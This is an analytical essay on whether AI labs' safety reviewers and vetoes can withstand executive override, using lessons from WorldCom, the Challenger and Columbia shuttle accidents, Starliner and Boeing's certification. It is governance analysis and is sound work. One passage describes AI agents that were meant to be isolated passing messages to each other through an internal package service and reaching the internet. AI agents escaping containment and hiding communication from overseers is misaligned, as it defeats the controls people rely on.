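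According to OpenAI's November account, the safety review before each move between research, internal use and public release covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The account is stronger evidence than the September aims because it describes current practice, but it doesn't suggest that the group has gained a veto over releases.

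### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies more on one named person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' 2025 policies, notes that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the trust that elects most of the directors. This is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because the directors receive these cases without having to ask.

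Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, an executive who overruled a safety finding would also need an explanation suitable for the company's next Risk Report. That report could come months later and would not have to mention that anyone had objected.

Google DeepMind's 2025 rules gave the decision to committees. When a model reached an alert threshold, the company would draw up a response plan and submit it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for review and approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A committee that must approve a plan has more power than one that only makes recommendations, because the plan cannot go ahead on the chief executive's word alone.

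Google DeepMind's rule introduces the councils with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so the company can choose which of them to ask. A manager who expects one council to refuse might take the plan to another. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company has done this, and different risks may well need different experts. The company could address this weakness by assigning each kind of risk to a particular council in advance.

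A committee can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. G42 scored well for its governance board but badly for naming risk owners, so it had established who discusses a danger but not who is accountable for it afterwards. For overrides, knowing who is accountable is at least as important, because a council's approval may be recorded as unanimous even though one senior member persuaded the others.

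### Would safety cases become a stamp of approval?

OpenAI's September guidelines rely on the safety case, and critics doubt that it is adequate. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a stricter scheme, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He expects even this to fail. The essay appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog, with feedback from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disclosed the Bing test in India.

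Westover's main argument starts from the claim that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements that people can dispute endlessly. Because there is great pressure to keep going, those disputes will tend to end in approval, and companies will continue as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

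The objection is stronger against OpenAI's version, where the people with the veto work for the company. A chief scientist has colleagues, shares and a research programme that depends on the training run, and so is less free than an auditor with other clients to resist pressure to approve a vague argument.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains part of the technical difficulty. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They miss risks if it is too tight and have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide. They also usually assume particular operating conditions and intended use. Long doubts that these steps carry over easily to advanced AI.

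The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the boundary problem. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. 日本時事新聞 describes how they left messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then reached the internet through the same service. A safety case that covered only the model and its sandbox could have been wrong even if it was careful and honest.

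Supporters of safety cases can concede much of this. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Two years before Westover's essay, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments support research on the method and help to build up independent reviewers. The method's immaturity can be a reason to develop it, and Westover too wants a science of risk assessment. But he does not think that slowing down should wait for one, and would start with simpler limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

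A better reply, at least for overrides, is that a weak written argument is easier to challenge than none. If a safety case includes the claim that agents cannot communicate, an engineer who knows about the package service can point to that claim and say it is false. She would have less to challenge if she had only a general assurance that the team has looked at containment. This works only if she can see the document and somebody has to answer her, so the dissent report and the veto seem more important than the quality of the first draft.

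It does not fully meet Westover's objection, because a reviewer can read a strong dissent and still approve the run. But the approval would be on file with the dissent, under the reviewer's name. It should become clearer whether OpenAI's vetoes hold in practice the first time one of the three veto holders vetoes a run that the chief executive wants.

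## Does dividing approval between people bind the most senior person?

OpenAI's training guidelines give several leaders a veto, so one person who favors a run can't start it alone. Accountants have long protected payments in a similar way through separation of duties, where no one person can both start and approve a task.

Suppose an office manager enters a request to pay a supplier $40,000, and a colleague in accounts checks it against the contract before releasing the money. If she has invented the supplier, she needs her colleague to be either careless or also dishonest. The colleague may also catch an honest mistake, such as an extra zero.

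Separation of duties works less well when the finance director wants the payment made. The employee who enters the request and the employee who releases it both work for him, so he can tell each to do their part. Neither has to be dishonest, because each may assume he has a good reason. The control binds people below the two employees' first shared manager, but it does little to bind that manager or anyone above.

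Adding approvers doesn't help much if the same boss can pressure them all. Suppose each approver, working independently, misses a bad payment one time in five. Two approvers would both miss it 4% of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that in one case in ten, their boss pressures them all into signing. Two approvers would then let through 13.6% of bad payments, and three would still let through 10.7%. These figures are invented, but with any similar numbers, the boss's pressure soon matters more than the number of signatures.

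### How WorldCom's executives got their entries made

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, went bankrupt in July 2002 after disclosing an accounting fraud. Three new directors investigated for the board, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries made from 1999 to 2002. The directors could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers, so they relied on documents and other employees. Thornburgh (2003), the examiner in the bankruptcy case, told the Senate of a "broad breakdown" in WorldCom's internal controls.

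Most of the false entries reduced reported line costs, which were what WorldCom paid to carry calls and data. WorldCom reported line costs of about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was often above 50%. At first, finance executives improperly drew on money set aside for future bills. When that ran low, Sullivan had staff record line costs as assets. A company must deduct a phone bill from its profit at once, but it can spread the cost of a new cable over many years. In the second quarter of 2001, recording $560 million of line costs as assets turned a loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

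WorldCom had divided this work among separate groups that entered transactions, tracked assets and reported on spending. Capital spending normally needed a formal authorisation, but Sullivan's entries skipped it. In April 2001 a manager in General Accounting booked a $771 million cut in line costs from a single page of amounts and account numbers. She saw nothing odd in this, since she often booked entries of $500 million or more without detailed support. Two quarters later, Myers gave the head of capital reporting the next figure on a Post-it note.

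The other groups had to change their own records to match, so several people had a chance to object, and some did. A manager in capital reporting refused to allocate the false spending to different parts of the business, and his boss did it instead. In early 2002 the head of Property Accounting refused to book an $818 million entry and said that nobody in his group would do it. An accountant in General Accounting booked it two weeks later. The entry did not need any particular person's consent, so the executives could keep asking until somebody agreed.

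Employees went along for various reasons. WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and many feared for their jobs. The head of capital reporting worried about his immigration status. Others trusted Sullivan, who had won an award from *CFO Magazine*, and assumed he had found a legitimate way to do it. When an employee at a subsidiary refused to reduce line costs without support, Myers threatened to fly to Washington and book the entry himself.

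Sullivan had also given seven managers $20,000 each out of his bonus. They said he asked for nothing in return, and he may simply have been generous, but the money cannot have made them more willing to challenge him.

### How the internal auditors found them

Staff in Property Accounting told the investigators they had nowhere to complain. Their own bosses were asking for the entries, and the staff understood that Internal Audit, which checked the company's controls, reported to Sullivan.

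They were largely right about the reporting line. Cynthia Cooper, who ran Internal Audit, reported to Sullivan for many purposes, and until 2002 her team mostly examined operations and left the accounts to the outside auditors. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of security for the accounting system to keep Internal Audit out of the area showing corporate adjustments, and the employee did so. Later that year the team received a chart with $2.3 billion of capital spending labelled "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. An auditor asked what it was for. In the final report the figure was $174 million, with a footnote. One team member said they had wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

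In May 2002 Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit. The head of capital reporting mentioned "prepaid capacity", which he said he did not understand. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter, but she carried on. Once her colleague Gene Morse had access to the journal entries, which record individual changes to the accounts, he soon found the first false one because its amount was so large and round. On 17 June Cooper and another auditor asked an accountant about the entries. The accountant referred them to her director, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he was not going to create any.

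Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, chair of the board's audit committee, who encouraged her to continue. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs. The board dismissed Sullivan, and Myers resigned.

Reporting to Sullivan did not stop the auditors from exposing him, so the reporting line does not explain the whole delay. It probably made them more timid in 2001. It also kept information from them. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that any employee had raised accounting concerns with Internal Audit before April 2002, although dozens of people may have had some idea of what was happening. The department was also short of staff, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. Ebbers's resignation in April may also have mattered.

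### What auditors now have to assume

WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, rated the company's fraud risk as no more than moderate and relied on the company's controls without testing them properly. It also did not tell the audit committee when managers refused to let it see the general ledger, the company's main accounting record.

Today's auditing standards don't let an auditor rule out what COSO calls management override just because the managers seem trustworthy. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, from the regulator of American company auditors, notes that fraud often involves overriding controls that otherwise appear to work. It therefore requires three kinds of test:

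- **Journal entries.** Auditors look for entries that people made after the end of a quarter, in round numbers, in rarely used accounts or with little explanation. WorldCom had entries of exactly $334,000,000 and $560,000,000, both made weeks after a quarter had ended.
- **Estimates.** Auditors compare last year's estimates with what happened. A company that guesses wrong about unpaid bills may be unlucky, but if every wrong guess raises its profit, the managers may be biased.
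- **Unusual transactions.** Auditors ask what business purpose a strange deal serves, and whether someone may have arranged it to mislead investors.

The international equivalent is IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires similar tests at every company, however low the auditor rates the risk of override. Auditors must also make some checks unpredictable and get evidence that the list of journal entries is complete. IAASB's guide to the changes, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), adds that auditors must now find out how the company's whistleblower programme works.

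The value of these tests depends on how well auditors carry them out. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm summary, lists failings that the regulator's staff commonly find. Some auditors never check that the list of entries is complete, and some test none of the entries that meet their own criteria for possible fraud. An executive who has read the standards can also make false entries harder to detect, for example by avoiding round numbers.

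### Making the executive sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed a month after WorldCom's announcement, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have evaluated the company's controls and have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

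This addresses the weakness in separation of duties more directly than adding another approver would, because it puts a duty on the people above all the approvers. A chief executive who has signed the accounts will find it harder to say they were somebody else's job.

A chief executive who certifies false accounts can still say that he did not know they were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case later held him responsible and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion. Ebbers was sentenced to 25 years in prison for offences that existed before the act.

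The wider evidence is mildly encouraging. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that research had not firmly established the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as the cause. The effect of the certifications is particularly hard to isolate because the act also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened audit committees.

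Override still happens. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly studies frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *2024 report to the nations* (2024) attributed 19% of cases to someone overriding existing controls and 32% to a lack of controls. The latest study, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to the Mexican chapter's version, *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), these two causes together still account for more than half of frauds. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when an ordinary employee was.

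Override explains only part of that gap, because executives also have access to more money. The study also leaves out undiscovered frauds. It still suggests that checks by other people help. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, reports that median losses were 55% lower in organisations with management review and 50% lower in those with surprise audits. The controls may account for only part of these differences, since well-run organisations probably have more controls and also less fraud for other reasons.

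An AI company could require such a signature without waiting for a law. Before a major release, its chief executive would certify in writing that he had told the board about every objection from the safety reviewers. A false certificate would not carry a prison sentence, but it would be much easier to prove than a misleading remark in a meeting.

### Two approvals for a model

For an AI release, the two approvers might be the head of the product and the head of safety testing. They should have different managers, so that an executive anxious about the launch date doesn't control both people's pay and promotion. At Google, both of Bard's reviewers worked in Jen Gennai's group, so their agreement didn't stop her from changing their evaluation.

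Approvers who report to different managers usually have the same chief executive above them. Dividing approval between them would bind the chief executive only if at least one approver had a boss the chief executive doesn't control, such as a board committee that sets the approver's pay and has to agree to any dismissal. Even this would fail at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of directors.

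Software can enforce the rule. The release system would block a model until both approvals were recorded, and each approval would cover only one version of the model, with particular safeguards and a particular group of users. If an engineer then switched off a filter, the approvals would lapse. An executive could no longer go from person to person until somebody said yes, as WorldCom's did, because the system would accept approvals only from the two named approvers.

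The executive might then try to change who the approvers are. Somebody has to administer the release system, and that person can often add an approver or turn the check off. On GitHub, a popular service for storing code, branch protection rules can require a colleague's approval for a change, but by default they don't apply to a project's administrators. xAI said that somebody had circumvented its code review before Grok began talking about "white genocide". At WorldCom, the controller told the employee who managed access to the accounting system to keep the auditors out, and the employee did.

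Companies could require two people to approve any change to the check itself, one of them from outside the part of the company that wants the launch. The system could also alert the internal auditors whenever an administrator bypasses the check. Administrators do need some emergency powers, for example to withdraw a dangerous model at three in the morning, but a company could let one person withdraw a model while still requiring two to release one.

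The software cannot detect whether an approver has read the test results or signed under pressure from the boss. It also cannot control a copy of the model on someone else's system. If Microsoft already had its own copy of GPT-4, a release check at OpenAI would not have prevented the test in India.

### Checking launches afterwards

A company can also examine a sample of past launches, much as auditors examine journal entries. The three audit tests for management override apply fairly well to launches.

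| Audit test | Warning sign in the accounts | Possible warning sign in AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entries | A large, round, unexplained sum after the quarter ends | A late approval without reasons, from someone who rarely approves releases |
| Estimates | Errors that nearly always raise profit | Risk estimates that nearly always prove too low |
| Unusual transactions | A deal with no clear business purpose | Early access for one customer, with no good reason for skipping the review |

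The second test may be the most useful, because it could reveal a bias that no single launch would show. Suppose a company's reviewers predict before each of ten launches how often users will get past the safeguards, and the true rate is higher every time. Any one of these errors might be understandable, but ten in the same direction suggest that someone is pressuring the reviewers or that their method is poor.

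A purely random sample can easily miss a rare override. If a company makes 200 releases and updates in a year and five of them skip the review, a random sample of 20 has a 41% chance of including any of the five. Auditors would do better to check every major model and choose the smaller updates partly by warning signs. They would also need a complete list of releases and updates, preferably from the servers that run the models, since a launch team that skipped the review might also leave the launch off its own list.

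Auditing a sample of past launches comes too late to prevent any overrides it finds. It could still discourage later ones if executives believe someone will check and auditors can report their findings to someone other than those executives.

### Internal audit at AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving this kind of work to a permanent audit team that reports directly to the board. Product teams would still manage the risks of what they build, and risk specialists would advise and challenge them. The auditors would check how well both groups did this. They would not approve releases themselves, so they would not have to defend their own decisions when they later reviewed a release.

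The auditors would ask whether the company was testing for the right dangers and whether its laboratory results would hold in real use. They would sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seemed too convenient. They would also use interviews, documents and meetings to check that the company was following its own frontier safety framework. An engineer who thought a manager was hiding a problem could go to them in confidence. Judging from public information, Schuett found that none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team.

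The proposal could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which might have taken weeks or months more to fix. He argues that such a delay could be in a company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. It is also hard to find people who understand both auditing and advanced AI, and a weak team could miss most problems and still reassure the board.

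Senior managers may capture the auditors, which is the most serious limit on using audits to control overrides. Schuett warns that these managers often find informal ways to influence a team that is independent on paper, and he recommends adding outside auditors. He does not think these problems outweigh the benefits.

WorldCom's managers had considerable influence over Internal Audit. They helped choose what it audited and kept it out of part of the accounts. An AI company could make such influence harder to gain by having the board choose the head of internal audit and set the department's budget, and by giving the auditors their own access to test results and release records.

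The board would also have to use these powers. WorldCom's audit committee had a say in appointing and dismissing the head of Internal Audit, and someone from the department attended every meeting. But the committee met for only three to five hours a year and played little part in deciding what the auditors examined.

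## Can engineers be given authority that managers cannot overrule?

Internal auditors mostly review decisions after executives have made them. NASA has tried to protect its engineers' judgement beforehand, by requiring managers to get the agreement of its technical authority before they waive a safety requirement. The technical authority is made up of engineers with their own budget and reporting line, and NASA created it after losing two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. In American aviation, by contrast, some of a manufacturer's own employees certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

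### Six waivers before Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, traced the problem back several years. From December 1982 NASA classed the seal as "Criticality 1", meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle and nothing else would prevent this. In 1985 a booster came back with damage to the backup O-ring in a different joint, a sign that the primary one had failed. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which formally blocked later flights unless someone waived it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall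 Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row.

Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, and the waivers were on file. But the launch director and two senior shuttle officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers, so the overrides were informal to the people responsible for the launch. Mulloy had also imposed the constraint himself, so one person could both block a launch and lift the block. Aldrich might still have learned of the damage from a log of flight anomalies, but the booster project had decided not to count O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

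Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the seals and that the readiness reviews would show it. The Commission found no mention of the seals in the readiness review for Challenger's last flight.

All six flights returned safely, which must have made each new waiver easier to sign. But six safe flights were weak evidence of safety, because if a flaw destroys one flight in ten, six flights in a row will still succeed 53% of the time.

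### How Thiokol gave up its veto

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch time would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference that evening, the engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not recommend launching against Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

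Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol had a veto in practice, but the company gave it up about half an hour later. Thiokol asked for a private discussion, in which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs of soot from earlier flights. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly testified that Mason told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Joe Kilminster, made the final decision. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

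The objection went no higher. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich later that night about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. He said afterwards that the matter had been resolved at his level and that no launch rule covered the joint's temperature, so there was nothing to waive. The launch director told the inquiry that he would not have launched if he had known of the objection. The Rogers Commission noted, in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

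The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said the remarks about being appalled had made little difference to him. Both were defending their own conduct, but their accounts are compatible with a good deal of pressure, since Thiokol's managers could see that their customer was unhappy without being told to reconsider.

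The engineers' case also had a weakness. One booster had leaked soot on a 75°F day, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. The flight record held stronger evidence, but nobody on the call compared the cold flights with the warm ones. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered seal damage, while three of the 20 warmer flights had. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

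Lund testified that he changed his mind because he felt he had to prove the booster would fail, and he couldn't. Before that evening, Thiokol usually had to prove to Marshall that its booster was ready to fly. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case.

### Did the managers break the rules?

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that discussion of the accident has been dominated by the Commission's interpretation, which is that managers knew of a danger and concealed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this interpretation in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her conclusions for an aviation audience.

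Vaughan began by asking whether the managers' rule violations amounted to misconduct, and found that many of the supposed violations broke no rules. Mulloy's waivers, for example, followed normal NASA procedure. Over several years, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall found unexpected damage, studied it and concluded that the seal still had enough margin. After the next safe flight, that amount of damage seemed ordinary, and slightly worse damage no longer looked alarming. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The deviance was from what the designers had originally expected, and it could become large without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything.

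Her account explains the waivers better than it explains the last evening, when the engineers did recognise the danger. She attributes their defeat largely to the same culture, which expected engineers to support their claims with numbers and work through proper channels. That seems right about Boisjoly, though it may be too kind to the managers who stopped listening to him.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If bad managers caused the accident, NASA could replace or punish them. If Vaughan is right, their replacements would probably drift in the same way, and the engineers might too. NASA would then need reviewers who had no schedule to meet and still held the hardware to its original requirements.

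### Columbia and the technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and the damaged wing failed during re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, so managers had come to see it mostly as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers again had to prove there was a danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it.

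The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the schedule had influenced managers. NASA had promised to launch a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board also found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. They were present during the flight but largely passive.

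The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so a project could no longer avoid logging damage by calling it normal.

NASA eventually set up three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. Their money comes from outside the programmes they review, and they report through their own chain to the head of NASA, the Administrator. Before a programme manager can accept a remaining danger to people, the rules require three separate agreements:

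- The technical authority agrees that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits.
- The people who will face the risk, or someone who speaks for them, consent to it.
- The manager formally accepts it.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, then take the document to the next level of management. They can appeal as far as the Administrator. At Thiokol in 1986, by contrast, Boisjoly believed he had done all he could once his managers stopped listening.

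Even this arrangement does not give engineers final authority. After informing the next level of the technical authority, a manager can go ahead "at risk" while a dispute is under way. The Administrator can also overrule everyone. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, launched it in July anyway. He explained publicly that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter in the space station. Both officials said they could accept a launch on that basis.

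Discovery came home safely, though that doesn't show Griffin was right. His decision was a formal override. He was entitled to make it, and Congress could see who had decided, why, and over what objections, and could question him. Few engineers would ask for more than this. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away managers' right to hear an engineer and then decide.

### Did the reform last?

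Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. The crew and ground controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA, which had planned a visit of eight to 14 days, then had to decide whether Starliner was safe enough to bring the astronauts home.

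Managers at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw the flight, were inclined to use Starliner. NASA's investigators later found that the technical authorities and others felt these managers undervalued or ignored their input. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the finding that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. One person remembered colleagues asking why they should bother to object when the man in charge was "driving in one direction".

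After months of tests, officials still could not tell whether the thrusters would fail again on the way home, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. In August 2024 they decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. It landed safely that September, but another thruster failed during the descent. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 in a capsule made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

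The dissent seems to have helped by forcing the extra analysis, although the uncertainty about the thrusters might have changed the decision anyway. Boisjoly and Thompson lost their argument in half an hour, whereas the Starliner engineers kept theirs going for more than two months, and NASA's leaders eventually chose the cautious course.

The investigation was much more critical of everything else. The investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom described yelling in meetings. Some also felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 38 years before the flight. SpaceQ (2026) lists overlapping roles and unclear authority among the findings. Managers in the Commercial Crew Program also felt overwhelmed by input from outside the program.

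Starliner's thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. Aerospace America reported that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, said the investigations of those flights had often stopped short of the underlying cause or accepted an unexplained anomaly. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for a crewed flight. If NASA followed its own rules, the technical authorities agreed to this, so their power to refuse did not help. They may not have known enough to use that power, because NASA had deliberately taken a hands-off approach to Boeing's work and so lacked the detailed knowledge to judge the capsule. Since early development, Starliner's design had lacked required backups for the burn that brings it out of orbit, but nobody identified this flaw until shortly before the crewed launch.

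The commercial pressure was unusual because Starliner's success mattered to the customer, NASA, as well as to Boeing. NASA already had SpaceX and wanted a second company able to carry astronauts. It admitted that it had let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions. Launch dates added to the pressure, as the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a scheduled launch.

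Isaacman said the failures of leadership were more troubling than the hardware and reached as high as the Administrator. This was easier for him to admit than for his predecessors, and he had flown twice with SpaceX. But the investigators began and finished their work before he took office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes". *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reported that Starliner's next flight, without a crew, is due in January 2027. Astronauts will not fly on it until 2028 because of further safety redesigns, according to Associated Press' *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

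The reform partly lasted. In 2024 NASA's engineers had a position from which they could insist on more analysis, but managers were not much more willing to listen to them than before.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot inspect every part of every new airliner, so it authorises manufacturers to do some of the work through a unit of their own employees. A member of Boeing's unit who decides that a plane does not meet the rules is acting for the FAA, but Boeing pays the member's salary and wants to deliver the plane.

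*FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (Claims Journal, August 2020) reported allegations that Boeing managers had harassed unit members to make them inspect faster and had threatened to replace them. One manager in the unit had reported undue pressure, and the FAA alleged that Boeing retaliated by refusing to interview this "highly qualified" person for a promotion.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people and led shareholders to sue the company's directors. The act made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with unit members, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting duties. It also required the FAA to approve new members, but it did not change who paid the members. In 2021, a government inspector general found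 that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure that unit members were "adequately independent", according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

In September 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the plane did not comply with the standards. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member gave in or whether the other employee was a supervisor. The employee's position matters because the 2020 law restricts only supervisors, and a colleague of the same grade who was worried about the delivery date could apply much the same pressure.

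The allegation was part of a larger case in which the FAA sought $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including some connected with a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen its safety culture. Michigan Public (2025) reported that accident investigators blamed the blowout on both lapses at Boeing and ineffective FAA inspections and audits.

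Boeing paid the full fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when Reuters reported it in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). By paying, Boeing settled the matter without a public hearing on who had pressured whom. The FAA said it had sought the largest penalty the law allowed, yet the fine was less than a tenth of the price of one 737 MAX. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, called such fines a "cost of doing business".

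Meanwhile, the FAA had begun to return certification authority to Boeing. In 2019 it had taken over issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In late September 2025, about two weeks after announcing the pressure case, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks. *La tremenda multa de 3,1 millones de dólares de la FAA*, by the Spanish blogger Wicho, reports that by October 2026 Boeing could again certify its own aircraft.

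One reasonable argument for delegation is that a certifier on the factory floor can see problems that a visiting inspector would miss. NASA's distance from Boeing worked against it on Starliner. But people who work that close to production need better protection than a small fine imposed on their employer years later.

### What AI safety teams have

An independent reviewer needs funding that the launch team does not control, enough information to know when to object, the ability to object without ending their career, and the power to veto. The table compares NASA's and Boeing's reviewers with those described in AI companies' published rules.

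| Reviewers | Separate money | Protected career | Information | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authorities | Yes | Partly, through their own reporting line | Poor during Starliner's development | Yes, but the Administrator can overrule it |
| Boeing's certifiers | No | Partly, through the 2020 law | Good | Yes, over what they certify |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None known | No, the chief executive appoints members for a year | Good, including test reports | No |
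| OpenAI's reviewers of training runs | None known | None known | Safety case and dissent report | Yes, if the guidelines work as described |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | None known | None known | Good, including specialists' comments | Final say on the risk assessment |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 rules) | None known | None known | Response plan | Yes, though the company can choose the council |

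In theory, reviewers at AI companies are fairly well informed, because they work beside the people who build the models. Some companies may have unpublished protections for employees who object, so "none known" may be unfair to them. But an employee deciding whether to object would probably want to see that protection in writing.

The Columbia board wanted its technical authority to have no responsibility for the schedule, and Lund's case shows why. He was both an engineer and a manager, and the other managers only had to appeal to his role as a manager to change his mind. OpenAI's head of research, who can veto training runs, has a similar double role. The head of safety is better placed to hold a veto, as long as nobody judges that person on launch dates.

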